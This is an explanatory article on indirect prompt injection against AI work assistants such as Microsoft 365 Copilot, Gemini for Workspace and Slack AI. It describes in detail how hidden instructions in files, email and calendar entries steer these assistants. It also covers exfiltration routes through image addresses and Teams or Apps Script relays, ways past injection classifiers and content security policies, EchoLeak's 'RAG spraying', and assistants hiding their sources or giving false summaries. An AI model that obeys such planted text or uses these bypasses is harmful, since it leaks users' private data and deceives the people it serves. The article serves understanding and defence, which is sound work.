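# Hidden instructions in documents, email and calendar entries read by AI work assistants

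## How a work assistant reads mail and files, and why their text can steer it

A work assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Google's Gemini for Workspace, is an AI feature that summarises, searches or edits a user's email, files, chats and calendar. It uses a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text (a token) from the text it already has. Some of that text comes from strangers. Anyone who can send the user an email, document or calendar invitation can include instructions for the assistant, which may follow them.

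Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions to the model arrive in content it reads rather than from the user. Microsoft calls it a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. A hidden instruction is injected text that the human reader is unlikely to see, such as white letters on a white page. An attack can send private data to the attacker, give the user a false summary, or make the assistant send or change something the user never asked it to. Nearly all recorded cases from 2023 to December 2026 are researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims, so they show that an attack can work but give little evidence of how often criminals try it.

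### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a finance manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to "summarise this week's messages about the budget". According to Microsoft, the software searches for relevant material before it sends the request to the model. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft's programs access to an organisation's mail, documents, chats and calendars. This step, called retrieval, picks passages from the user's data and gives them to the model.

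Retrieval runs under delegated permissions, so the assistant can read whatever the user who asks can read. Microsoft presents this as a protection, and it does stop colleagues from prying, since a junior clerk cannot use Copilot to read the chief executive's mailbox. It also brings in files that colleagues have shared with too many people, a problem known as oversharing, which organisations try to contain with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential". But the permission check tests only whether the manager may read an item, not who wrote it. An email from an unknown supplier passes as easily as the manager's own notes, because both are in her mailbox and she may read them.

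The search matches meaning as well as keywords. Microsoft uses what it calls a semantic index, which represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. In Microsoft's example, a user wants the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the index widens the search to words like "elated" and "amazed". For the finance manager, the search would find a message about next year's spending plan even if it never used the word "budget". This also helps an attacker, who doesn't have to guess her exact words, only a subject that people in her position are likely to ask about. The EchoLeak attack of 2025 used an email written to match several such subjects.

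Suppose the search returns ten passages: five from colleagues' emails, two from a spreadsheet, one from a chat, one from the calendar entry for Thursday's budget meeting, and one from the supplier's email. The software combines these with the manager's request, any earlier messages in the conversation, and usually some standing instructions from the vendor. Together they form the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes its answer. Copilot then consults Graph and the index again and sends the app a response, along with a command if the task calls for one. A bad instruction can only spoil or misuse the answer if the assistant can only display text, but it may trigger an action under the manager's own account if the assistant can also send mail or edit files.

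She never opened the supplier's email. Researchers call an attack like this zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the item or click anything. The term is a slight exaggeration, since most of these attacks still don't take effect until the victim asks the assistant an ordinary question.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell an order from a message

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They saw that when an application retrieves text, someone other than the user can attack it by leaving instructions where it will retrieve them. The programmer Simon Willison had coined "prompt injection" the year before, but most people still pictured the attacker as the user, trying to make a chatbot misbehave. The paper named email as one way to deliver the instructions, and assistants that read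 mail, hold personal data and send messages as an obvious target. Greshake and colleagues ran their attacks on Bing Chat and on mock applications of their own, including one that could read and send email. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so their claim about it was a prediction.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as the name box of a web form, and careless code pastes it into a query that the database then runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the user's text through a separate slot. The database engine never treats text from that slot as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that this remedy does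 not carry over to language models, because a model has no separate slot and predicts what comes next from a single sequence of tokens.

The lack of a boundary between instructions and data begins with how the model represents words. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that ordinary models embed instructions and data in the same way. The word "forward" therefore starts out as the same numbers in the manager's request and in the supplier's email. Applications put labels around text to mark which part is the user's and which is a document, but the labels are also tokens. Training can teach a model to give them weight, but it can't guarantee that the model will always follow them.

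Measurements support this, at least for models from 2024. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating the two in any of them. Putting instructions in the system prompt (the part of the context meant for the developer) and data in the user's part did not solve the problem. Neither careful wording nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* attempts a deeper fix by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so that every token enters the model marked as instruction or data. This improves separation scores even without special safety training. The embeddings seem the right place to intervene, though better scores do not guarantee that a model will always keep instructions and data separate.

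A clean fix is also unlikely for a reason that has little to do with engineering. Retrieved text is supposed to influence the answer. If a colleague writes "please use the revised March figures, not the old ones", a good summary of the budget messages should use the revised figures. The manager might also tell the assistant to do whatever Anna asked for in her last email. An assistant that ignored every imperative sentence in the manager's mail would be worse at its job. Whether a sentence counts as an order depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the assistant can't reliably tell either from the words alone.

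A model does not follow every instruction hidden in the text it reads. Its output varies from run to run, so an injection that fails once may work the next time. Since an attacker can send another email for free, an injection that works only occasionally may be enough.

### Where instructions hide, and why the model still receives them

A person reads a document through a program such as Word or Outlook, which applies colours, sizes, positions and rules about what to show. The model typically gets the output of an extractor, a program that pulls the text out of the file and drops most of the formatting. If formatting is all that hides a sentence from the person, the model can get that sentence along with the visible text, even though it gets less information about how the document looks.

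Li (2026) explains how this works in Office files in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. A Word document is a compressed archive of files whose markup separates the text from the properties that control its display, so an extractor can collect the text without working out how the page would look. Developers have good reason to do this. Plain text is easy to split into passages for retrieval, and Li estimates that rendering a document as images and having a model look at them costs about a hundred times as much as extracting the text.

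White text and tiny text are the simplest cases. Colour and size matter only to the screen, so a white sentence that goes through an extractor comes out as an ordinary sentence. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes the variants in PDFs and web pages: letters of zero size, letters with zero opacity, text placed outside the visible area of the page. It also notes that many academic papers have turned up with white-lettered prompts in them, which makes this one of the few hiding places with a record of use outside the laboratory. (Their presumable targets were AI reviewers, not work assistants.)

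Word also has a built-in setting that marks text as hidden. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, ran 13 extraction tools on Office files, and all nine that handle Word documents included this text in their output. Six of the eight that handle Excel also output hidden sheets. The extractor reads through the workbook's contents, where a hidden sheet is like any other except for a setting that stops Excel from showing its tab. The survey excluded white text, tiny text and speaker notes, on the ground that Office displays these somewhere.

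Speaker notes and comments are legitimate parts of a file that the ordinary view leaves out, so text placed there needs no disguise. A slide show does not display the presenter's notes, and a spreadsheet keeps cell comments collapsed. Li examined ten text extractors and found 19 places in Office files where at least one of them extracted text that a person would not see. One popular converter, markitdown, extracted speaker notes, hidden slides, text positioned beyond the edge of the slide and the descriptions attached to pictures.

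A filter that rejected such files would be useless in an office. In a sample of real documents, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets and cell comments in 5%. People who write speaker notes may well want the assistant to find them.

Email offers more ways to hide text, because many messages are written in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The sender can hide a passage, push it off the screen, or put it in a comment visible only in the source code. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites earlier work in which HTML comments disappeared from the rendered view but stayed in the raw text that went to the model. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) built 6,200 test pages around hidden passages, off-screen text, picture descriptions, accessibility labels and zero-width characters, chosen because they commonly survive conversion to plain text. These pages imitate social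 media, not mailboxes. HTML email uses the same markup, so a sender could use the same methods, though a mail system may clean markup more strictly.

Text in a calendar entry can go unnoticed because the week view shows only a title and a time, and may cut the title short. Reading the description takes a click, and a long one also takes scrolling. Microsoft lists calendar events among the data that Copilot draws on, and a program that fetches the event's record can get the whole description. An outsider can supply all of this text by sending an invitation.

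Invisible Unicode characters differ from everything above because they are text, not formatting, so stripping formatting doesn't remove them. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character, including some with no visible shape. How many of these survive depends on the file. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which studied them as a way to trace text, put 130 into PDFs and recovered 20 with one font and only 2 with another. In online posts and articles, they survived intact both when the text was copied and pasted and when it was taken from the page source.

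Vendors do not publish how their assistants extract text from files, so outsiders have to test the finished products to learn how much hidden text reaches the model. In October 2026 Li gave Microsoft 365 Copilot a compliance report with a false security certification in hidden Word text and a false vendor approval in a picture description, and asked for a summary. Copilot adopted the planted claims in all ten trials, without a warning. Gemini and Claude did the same, while ChatGPT adopted them in none. The test shows that hidden text reaches the model, but not whether the model would follow instructions hidden in the same place, because Li planted false facts in an uploaded file rather than instructions in a retrieved email.

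A more capable model does not necessarily help, because it can only work with the text the extraction software gives it. Liu and colleagues tested three Claude models of very different strength with the same extraction software, and all three picked up planted content through the same 16 of 21 mechanisms.

An extractor that showed the model exactly what a person would see would be a real improvement, but it would not stop injections in visible text. Li proposes a tool that does roughly this in about half a millisecond per document. Hiding an instruction only keeps a person from noticing it, and in the budget example the person never looked. Microsoft notes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that even a plain text file, with no formatting, can carry an injection.

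### How data gets out

Steering the model is not yet theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data, and "lethal trifecta" is his name for the combination:

- the system has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, that is, text an attacker could have written;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

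A work assistant has access to private data and reads mail from strangers because people buy it for those tasks. Products differ in the exit channel, the route by which data reaches the attacker.

Of the ways an attacker can get data out, an image address requires the least action from the victim. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a picture is written as a short description followed by the web address where the picture is stored. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the model to find the budget total and end its answer with a picture whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the total. The total leaks only when the manager's browser displays the answer. To load the picture, the browser sends the full path, including the total, to the attacker's server, and the attacker reads it in the server's log. This works even if no picture exists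 at that address. The manager may see a broken-image icon or nothing at all, and she doesn't have to click on anything.

A link works the same way, except that she must click it. Tools offer other routes. For example, an assistant that can write to a public site can publish the data there. Microsoft also mentions a one-bit channel, where the attacker learns something from whether the assistant used a tool.

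Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts between 2023 and 2025, and says that almost all the vendors fixed them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. This approach is sound because an application can refuse to load images from unknown servers every time, whatever the model writes, whereas a model follows or ignores an instruction only with some probability. But the model remains as easy to steer as before, so an attacker who finds another open channel can still use it to steal data.

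### False answers, unwanted actions and the confused deputy

Blocking every route by which data could leave would not prevent attacks that do harm without stealing anything. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results and to leave one newspaper out of its answers, and pointed out that the same approach could hide particular emails from the user of a personal assistant. The attacker only needs to get untrusted content into the assistant's context. A finance manager who reads that a supplier's price rise "was agreed in March" may simply approve it. Li's planted facts can mislead a user in this way without containing any instructions, so strictly they are not prompt injection, and a filter that looks for instructions would not detect them.

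Hidden instructions can also cause unwanted actions. An assistant that can send messages might email a fraudulent link to the manager's colleagues. The email would come from her real account and pass the usual checks against forged senders. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an unintended action, reasoning that text in the context is there to influence the output. A summary that is merely wrong may therefore not count, even if someone relied on it.

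Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has high privileges but acts for someone with low ones. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save their debugging output, and one user named a file in that directory that held the company's billing records. He presumably could not have written to that file himself, but the compiler had permission, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost.

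The work assistant fits the description, with one difference. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Some came from the user and some was its own, and the compiler had no way to specify which it was using. The assistant's authority comes only from the manager, but its instructions can come from her or from the supplier. He has no right to open her files, yet his email can get the assistant to use her right to open them. Every permission check succeeds because each one checks the manager's permissions.

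Hardy's solution was to require a user who wanted output in a certain file to give the compiler a token, called a "capability", that both named the file and proved the right to write there. The user in the story would have had no such token. With a language model, it is hard to see what the token would attach to, because by the time the model acts, the manager's request and the supplier's sentences are part of one text. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and argues that designers should limit what a confused model can do instead of hoping to end the confusion.

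He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. For the budget request, this would mean that once the supplier's email enters the context, the assistant may do only what the supplier could do. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing the supplier's message with the manager's own spreadsheet, which is much of what she wanted it for.

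## 2023 and 2024: the first demonstrations

Instructions in a stranger's text could make the first AI work assistants use anything the user was allowed to read. Researchers demonstrated this in products from Google, Microsoft and Slack between September 2023 and September 2024.

### A way out through Google's own servers

In 2023 Google connected Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Security researcher Johann Rehberger soon built a working attack, which he described in *Hacking Google Bard* on his blog, Embrace The Red. An attacker could share a Google Doc containing instructions with someone who hadn't asked for it. Once the user brought the document into a conversation, the instructions made Bard copy the conversation's opening words into an image address. The user's browser sent those words to the attacker as soon as it displayed the answer.

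Google's defence against this exit channel was a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load things from, which kept the browser from fetching images from unknown servers. But the list included Google's own domains, where anyone can run a small program using Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its office software. The policy therefore allowed requests to programs that outsiders controlled. Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever it received in his own document.

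Rehberger reported the attack on 19 September 2023, and a month later Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. The policy had not changed and images still loaded, so he guessed that Google was now filtering data out of the addresses. In December he reported a similar flaw in NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of uploaded documents. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* describes how text in one document could make NotebookLM send out sales figures from another. Google confirmed that this was also a vulnerability.

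The Bard attack took only what the user had already typed or seen in the chat, and did not make Bard search for anything else.

### An email that made Copilot search for others

Microsoft had already blocked the use of images to get data out of Bing Chat after an earlier report from Rehberger, so he needed a different method for his next attack, on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack chain he built.

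The user receives an email or shared document containing the attacker's instructions and asks Copilot to summarise it. Following the instructions, Copilot searches the mailbox for another message without asking the user. Rehberger targeted sales figures and one-time login codes for Slack in his demonstrations. Copilot then rewrites the text of the message it found in Unicode tag characters, which mirror ordinary letters and digits but are invisible, and adds them to a link. The user sees a harmless-looking link and an invitation to click it for details. If she clicks, the attacker receives the full address, including the invisible characters, and decodes the message.

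Copilot wrote these characters itself, and they hid the stolen data rather than an instruction. Even a hurried user might have hesitated to click a link with someone's email visible in it. Copilot could not produce the encoding from a request alone, so Rehberger included a worked example in the instructions.

The search is the most worrying step because it let the attacker use one email to control what else Copilot retrieved. He was no longer limited to what the user had asked about and could go after anything in her mailbox or files that he could describe well enough for a search to find. The attack's weak point was that no data leaked unless the user clicked the link.

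Microsoft was slow to consider the parts of the attack together. On 17 January 2024 Rehberger reported only that Copilot would write invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He objected that the trick would be more serious as part of a longer attack, but got no answer. On 10 February he sent the complete chain, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case. He planned to present the attack at a conference in April, but Microsoft asked him to wait until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on a fix. By 2 July the attack had stopped working. He published his account on 24 August, after Microsoft had reviewed it.

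Microsoft never told him what it had changed. He could see that Copilot had not displayed links for some months, which was enough to stop this attack, but injected text could still steer Copilot. He had also recommended that Copilot not display the invisible characters or call its tools automatically, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether it made either change.

### A public message and a private key

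Slack AI answers a user's questions by searching messages in their private channels and in every public channel in the company's workspace, including those they have never joined. PromptArmor, a firm that checks AI products for security problems, found that a message in a public channel could therefore expose the contents of a private one.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could steal an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service) that a developer has saved in a private Slack channel. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but can't see that channel. He creates a public channel with himself as the only member and posts one message there. When the developer later asks Slack AI for her key, it finds both her note and his message, because both are about the key. His message instructs Slack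 AI to display a fake error with a link for logging in again, and to add the key to the link's address. If she clicks the link, the attacker gets the key.

The attacker didn't have to know the key, or even what kind of secret people kept in their private channels. The developer would also have had trouble finding out what had happened, because Slack AI cited only her own private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel in a second demonstration, where the link led to a phishing page, so its citations were unreliable but not always wrong.

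PromptArmor reported this to Slack on 14 August 2024. After some questions, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the first video showed information that someone had posted in a public channel, which every member of a workspace can search, and called this "intended behavior". Slack was right about who can read public channels, but PromptArmor's complaint was about what a public message could make the assistant do with private ones. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day.

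In its statement of 21 August, Slack (2024) said that under very limited circumstances an attacker with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data. Slack did not say what the patch did. An attacker may not have needed an account, because Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files on the day of the report. PromptArmor thought it very likely that an outsider could now carry out the attack through a PDF with white text that an employee downloaded and then uploaded to Slack. It had not tested this, because it had finished its tests before the change.

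### Bargury's talk at Black Hat

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury showed that an outsider could attack Microsoft Copilot without an account. Bargury co-founded the AI security company Zenity and is a former security architect at Microsoft. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists six demonstrations. Three start with a message from an outsider. The other three don't involve indirect prompt injection, because the attacker already controls an employee's account and uses Copilot to search it or to write phishing emails in the employee's style.

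The outsider could use an email, a calendar invitation or a message on Teams, Microsoft's chat program. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Copilot read Teams messages from other companies even if the user had not accepted them. The slides for the Black Hat talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), add that Copilot did not distinguish external messages from internal ones, so a stranger could pose as a colleague by using the colleague's name. The outsider could easily guess what the victim would ask because Microsoft suggested requests to users, the first of which was to summarise their email.

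In one demonstration, a user asked Copilot for a summary of her email. Hidden text in an email told Copilot to drop the summary and search the company's files to find out whether quarterly earnings had passed a certain figure. Copilot then ran one of two web searches, depending on the answer, and offered the user a link labelled as her email summary. Each search led to a different page on Bargury's own site, so the page she visited would reveal the answer. Willison points out in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the leak depended on tricking the user into clicking.

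This roundabout method was a response to Microsoft's controls. By then Copilot could search the web only through Bing, could not open the pages it found, and did not display web addresses or images chosen by the model. The attacker couldn't add stolen text to an address, but could have Copilot choose between existing pages. A choice between two pages reveals one bit of information. According to the slides, the method can leak 17 bits, enough to identify one page among 131,072 or spell three letters. Rehberger's chain could steal the text of an email, so Microsoft's restrictions had greatly reduced how much an attacker could take, though even one bit about unpublished earnings might be worth a lot to someone trading the shares.

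In the second demonstration, an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gives her the attacker's account number with a reference to a genuine company file. Copilot attaches references so that users can check its answers, and this one would reassure her. Bargury's team controlled which source the model cited with an email that imitated the format of retrieved passages. In the third demonstration, Copilot leads the user to a fake Microsoft login page that collects her password.

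Zenity Labs counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, none of which stopped these attacks as of 11 August 2024. It also estimated that if Microsoft blocked the wording used in the attacks, finding a replacement would take minutes on average and a few hours at most. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in that conclusion, though Rehberger's results also support it. Microsoft told the press it was working with Bargury on the problems. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, noted that the talk offered proofs of concept but no evidence that criminals were using Copilot in these ways.

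### Speaker notes and other false summaries

Several of the early tests showed only that an outsider could change what the assistant wrote. In early 2024 Rehberger sent three people, himself included, the same short biography of Albert Einstein by email, with visible instructions for Copilot in the text. Each of them then asked Copilot about the email. According to Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, Rehberger got a greeting from a pirate-themed chatbot. Copilot told the second reader that the email was not for him and that it had denied him access. It gave the third a proper summary, except that it replaced Einstein's university in Zurich with the University of Washington. Copilot could pick the right instruction for each reader because its context included the user's name. The context also included the user's job title and manager, so an attacker could write an email whose instructions took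 effect only when the chief executive asked about it.

The main documented case of instructions in speaker notes comes from HiddenLayer, another AI security company. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) describe making a presentation about Gemini's features and putting instructions in the notes of each slide. Instead of a summary, Gemini produced a five-line poem whose lines began with the successive words of a well-known 1980s song title. Gemini in Google Slides summarised a presentation as soon as someone opened the Gemini side panel, so the user didn't have to ask for a summary.

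The speaker notes altered Gemini's summary but did not make Gemini look for other files. No data left the account, so the test is not evidence that notes could have extracted anything. It does show that Gemini read speaker notes and could obey them, which means an attacker could have replaced the poem with a false sales figure.

The same researchers found that instructions in one file could alter Gemini's summary of another. They put a document about bananas and a document of instructions in the same Google Drive and asked Gemini to summarise the first. Gemini produced the output that the second specified. When they shared the instructions from a different account, Gemini at first replied that it could find nothing about bananas, although it suggested summarising the attacker's file. The attack worked across accounts after they renamed the instruction document so that its title mentioned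 bananas, presumably because retrieval then selected it.

They hid instructions in white text in a Gmail message. When a user asked about the email or her travel plans, Gemini displayed, as its own advice, a warning that someone had compromised her password and the address of a site where she should change it. Here too the attacker gained nothing unless the user acted on the warning, but a warning from a trusted assistant seems more likely to persuade her than the same words in a stranger's email.

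### What vendors counted as a vulnerability

Vendors generally made a fix when a report showed an attack leaking private data, but mostly made no changes when the attack only altered the assistant's answer.

| Report | Effect shown | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red on Bard, September 2023 | Chat text left through an image address | Google fixed it within a month |
| Embrace The Red on NotebookLM, December 2023 | One document's figures left on another's instructions | Google confirmed a vulnerability |
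| Embrace The Red on Copilot, January 2024 | Copilot wrote invisible characters | Microsoft closed it as low severity |
| Embrace The Red on Copilot, February 2024 | Email text left after a click | Microsoft opened a case, and the attack stopped working by July |
| Embrace The Red on Copilot, early 2024 | Different readers got different false answers | Microsoft saw no need for immediate servicing |
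| PromptArmor on Slack AI, August 2024 | A private key left after a click | Slack called the behaviour intended, then patched it |
| Martin and Yeung on Gemini, 2024 | False summaries and a phishing message | Google marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" |

Microsoft had already published its reasons in August 2023, when *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced a severity scale for AI flaws. The scale measures security impact and gives its top rating, Critical, to an injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions without the user doing anything. Rehberger's chain needed a click, so it did not fit that description. Microsoft assesses questions about the content of an answer separately, which explains why an email that changed an answer about Einstein's university could be a real, reproducible problem without being an urgent one.

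Google's reasons are harder to reconstruct, because it did not tell HiddenLayer which rule it had applied. Its criteria, published that October (Google, 2023), accept injections the victim can't see if they change the victim's account or belongings, and injections into tools whose responses feed decisions that directly affect users. They exclude problems Google already knows about and misleading content that a person generates in "your own session", an exclusion apparently meant for jailbreaks. The speaker notes do not fit these rules neatly, because they changed nothing in the account but could be the work of someone other than the person reading the summary. Google did tell the researchers that it already knew of the Slides problem, which alone would have ruled out a reward under its rules.

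Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* come closer to an explanation by separating security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from "abuse risks", which are often inherent to a product's features and call for safeguards instead. On that view, Gemini is working as intended when it reads a presentation's notes and uses them in its summary, and the attack misuses that feature.

This position has some merit. With no reliable fix for prompt injection, a ticket for every false summary would have stayed open indefinitely. Rehberger himself wrote that there wasn't much Microsoft could do about his Einstein email. Gavish (2026) still made a similar point for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

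The user's main remaining protection was a line under the answer saying that AI-generated content may be incorrect. Rehberger doubted that most people would take this to mean that an attacker might have written the answer. The line is weak protection for an employee about to pay an invoice. Bargury's bank-details attack could lead to a transfer to a criminal's account, which is hard to dismiss as a problem of content quality.

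Judging reports by their demonstrated impact also underrates incomplete attacks. In January 2024 Microsoft assessed the invisible characters in isolation, and less than four weeks later they were used to extract sales data from Copilot. HiddenLayer's speaker-notes attack was also incomplete, because it gave the attacker control of Gemini's output but no way to send data out. Whether an attacker can send data out depends on what the product can display, search or open, which changes as vendors add features.

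## January to June 2025: EchoLeak

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers had published by the end of 2024 could steal data only if the user clicked a link. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported an attack to Microsoft that needed no click. Aim named it EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities, the CVE list. The researchers had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

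*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own description of the attack. The attacker has no account in the victim's organisation, cannot query Copilot, and can only email an employee, from any address. If she later asks Copilot about a subject the email covers, Copilot retrieves part of the email along with genuine material. Its answer then includes an image whose address contains private data from the context, and her browser sends the data out when it tries to load the image. Microsoft had put barriers at several points along this route, and Aim found a way past each.

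### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The email first had to pass an injection classifier, a separate model that inspects incoming text and tries to block instructions aimed at the assistant. Aim wrote the instructions as ordinary work requests to the employee who received the email, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ravia blames the classifier's failure on a shortage of training data, since injections can be on any topic and in any tone or language, and good collections of real ones are scarce. More data would probably help only up to a point, because the wording alone doesn't always show whether a request is legitimate.

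Ravia doesn't mention white text or any other way of hiding the instructions. The attack worked without anyone opening the email, so Aim had little reason to hide anything in it.

The next barrier was a Microsoft filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. A Markdown link usually has the web address directly after the visible words. In a less common form, a short label follows the words and the address appears on a separate line, like a footnote. The filter didn't recognise this form, so Aim could have Copilot display a link to the attacker's site with private data in its address, although the employee still had to click it.

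An outside image could have sent the data as soon as the browser displayed the answer, without a click. Copilot filtered out the usual notation for such images but again missed the footnote form. However, the browser blocked the image from loading.

It refused because Copilot, like Bard, had a content security policy. A website sends this set of rules to the browser with a page, listing the permitted sources for each kind of content, such as scripts or images. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft standard from the web standards body W3C, allows an entry to name one host or use an asterisk to admit every subdomain of a site. W3C recommends such a policy as an extra layer of defence, not the first. The policy limits what injected content can do but doesn't keep it off the page.

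Copilot's list for images had more than two dozen entries, almost all of them Microsoft's own sites, and several used an asterisk. Aim searched these sites for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and internal web pages, but that service worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Aim found a better one in Microsoft Teams, which shows a preview when someone posts a link. A Microsoft server fetches the outside image for that preview, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

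The final version of the attack had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this Teams service and contained a second address, which led to the attacker's server and included the stolen data. The browser allowed the request because Teams was on the list. The Teams server then requested the second address, and the attacker could read the data in his server's log. Willison (2025) calls the Teams service an open redirect, meaning a page that sends the browser on to another address. "Relay" is more accurate, because the Teams server made the second request itself and a content security policy governs only the browser's requests.

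Rehberger had got past Google's policy in a similar way in 2023. A content security policy can check which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. Closing the Teams relay didn't remove this weakness, and in 2026 the ReLeak attack again used Microsoft's own services to get data out.

Copilot normally lists the sources of its answers, which might have led the employee to the attacker's email. Aim prevented this by adding a sentence that told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot then left the email out. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

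Some secondary accounts describe a different attack. In *Inside CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak)*, a post on the blog of the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, diskordia (2025) writes that the instructions were in Word documents and the speaker notes of presentations, and that criminals used them to steal data. Aim's report describes instructions in an email, and there is no record of criminals using the attack. Martin and Yeung did put instructions in speaker notes when they tested Gemini in 2024, but that was a different product and no data left the account. Because of this mistake, diskordia recommends removing speaker notes and hidden text from shared files, which may be sensible for other reasons but would not have protected anyone against EchoLeak.

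### One email under many headings

EchoLeak had no effect until the user asked Copilot a related question. SC Media notes that in Aim's demonstration video the victim first asks about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* also links the attack to such a question. The attacker therefore had to write an email that Copilot would retrieve for a question he couldn't see. Goldman writes that Copilot scans the user's emails in the background, which could suggest that delivering the email was enough.

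Aim didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so Ravia explains the method for a typical search that compares vectors. Such a search splits long texts into passages, gives each passage its own vector and returns those most similar to the vector of the user's question. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A short email has only one vector, so the search returns it only for questions whose vectors are close to that one. An attacker could study the victim and guess what she will ask, but Ravia considers this a relatively poor way to get an email retrieved.

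Covering many subjects works better. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the term for answering questions from retrieved text. An attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the search will split into passages. Aim chose the long email. Each section opened with a heading on a workplace topic, such as employee onboarding, common HR questions or leave of absence, followed by the attack instructions. The heading moved the passage's vector closer to its topic. Copilot had to retrieve only one section, because every section contained the instructions.

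The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An employee asks how to apply for parental leave, and the search returns the five passages most similar to her question. The attacker's email has six sections, on onboarding, HR questions, leave of absence, expenses, travel and payroll. These are the eight passages with the highest scores:

| Rank | Passage | Similarity to the question | Retrieved |
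|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company leave policy, parental leave | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | Attacker's section on leave of absence | 0.87 | Yes |
| 3 | HR's email about the leave form | 0.85 | Yes |
| 4 | Colleague's chat message about parental leave | 0.82 | Yes |
| 5 | Calendar entry for a talk on family benefits | 0.78 | Yes |
| 6 | Attacker's section on HR questions | 0.74 | No |
| 7 | Payroll notice about holiday pay | 0.69 | No |
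| 8 | Attacker's section on onboarding | 0.58 | No |

By writing six sections, the attacker gets one passage into the context. If he had written only about onboarding, his best score would have been 0.58 and the search would have left his email out.

The advantage grows as the employee asks more questions. Suppose, again for illustration, that her questions are spread evenly over 20 topics and that the search returns a section of the attacker's email only when she asks about that section's topic. An email on one topic then has a 5% chance of being retrieved with each question, or about 40% over ten questions. An email on six topics has a 30% chance with each question, or about 97% over ten.

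In Aim's test, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate. If a company has many good documents on a subject, they might push the attacker's section out of the top results. In the example, four more passages as relevant as the leave policy would have done this.

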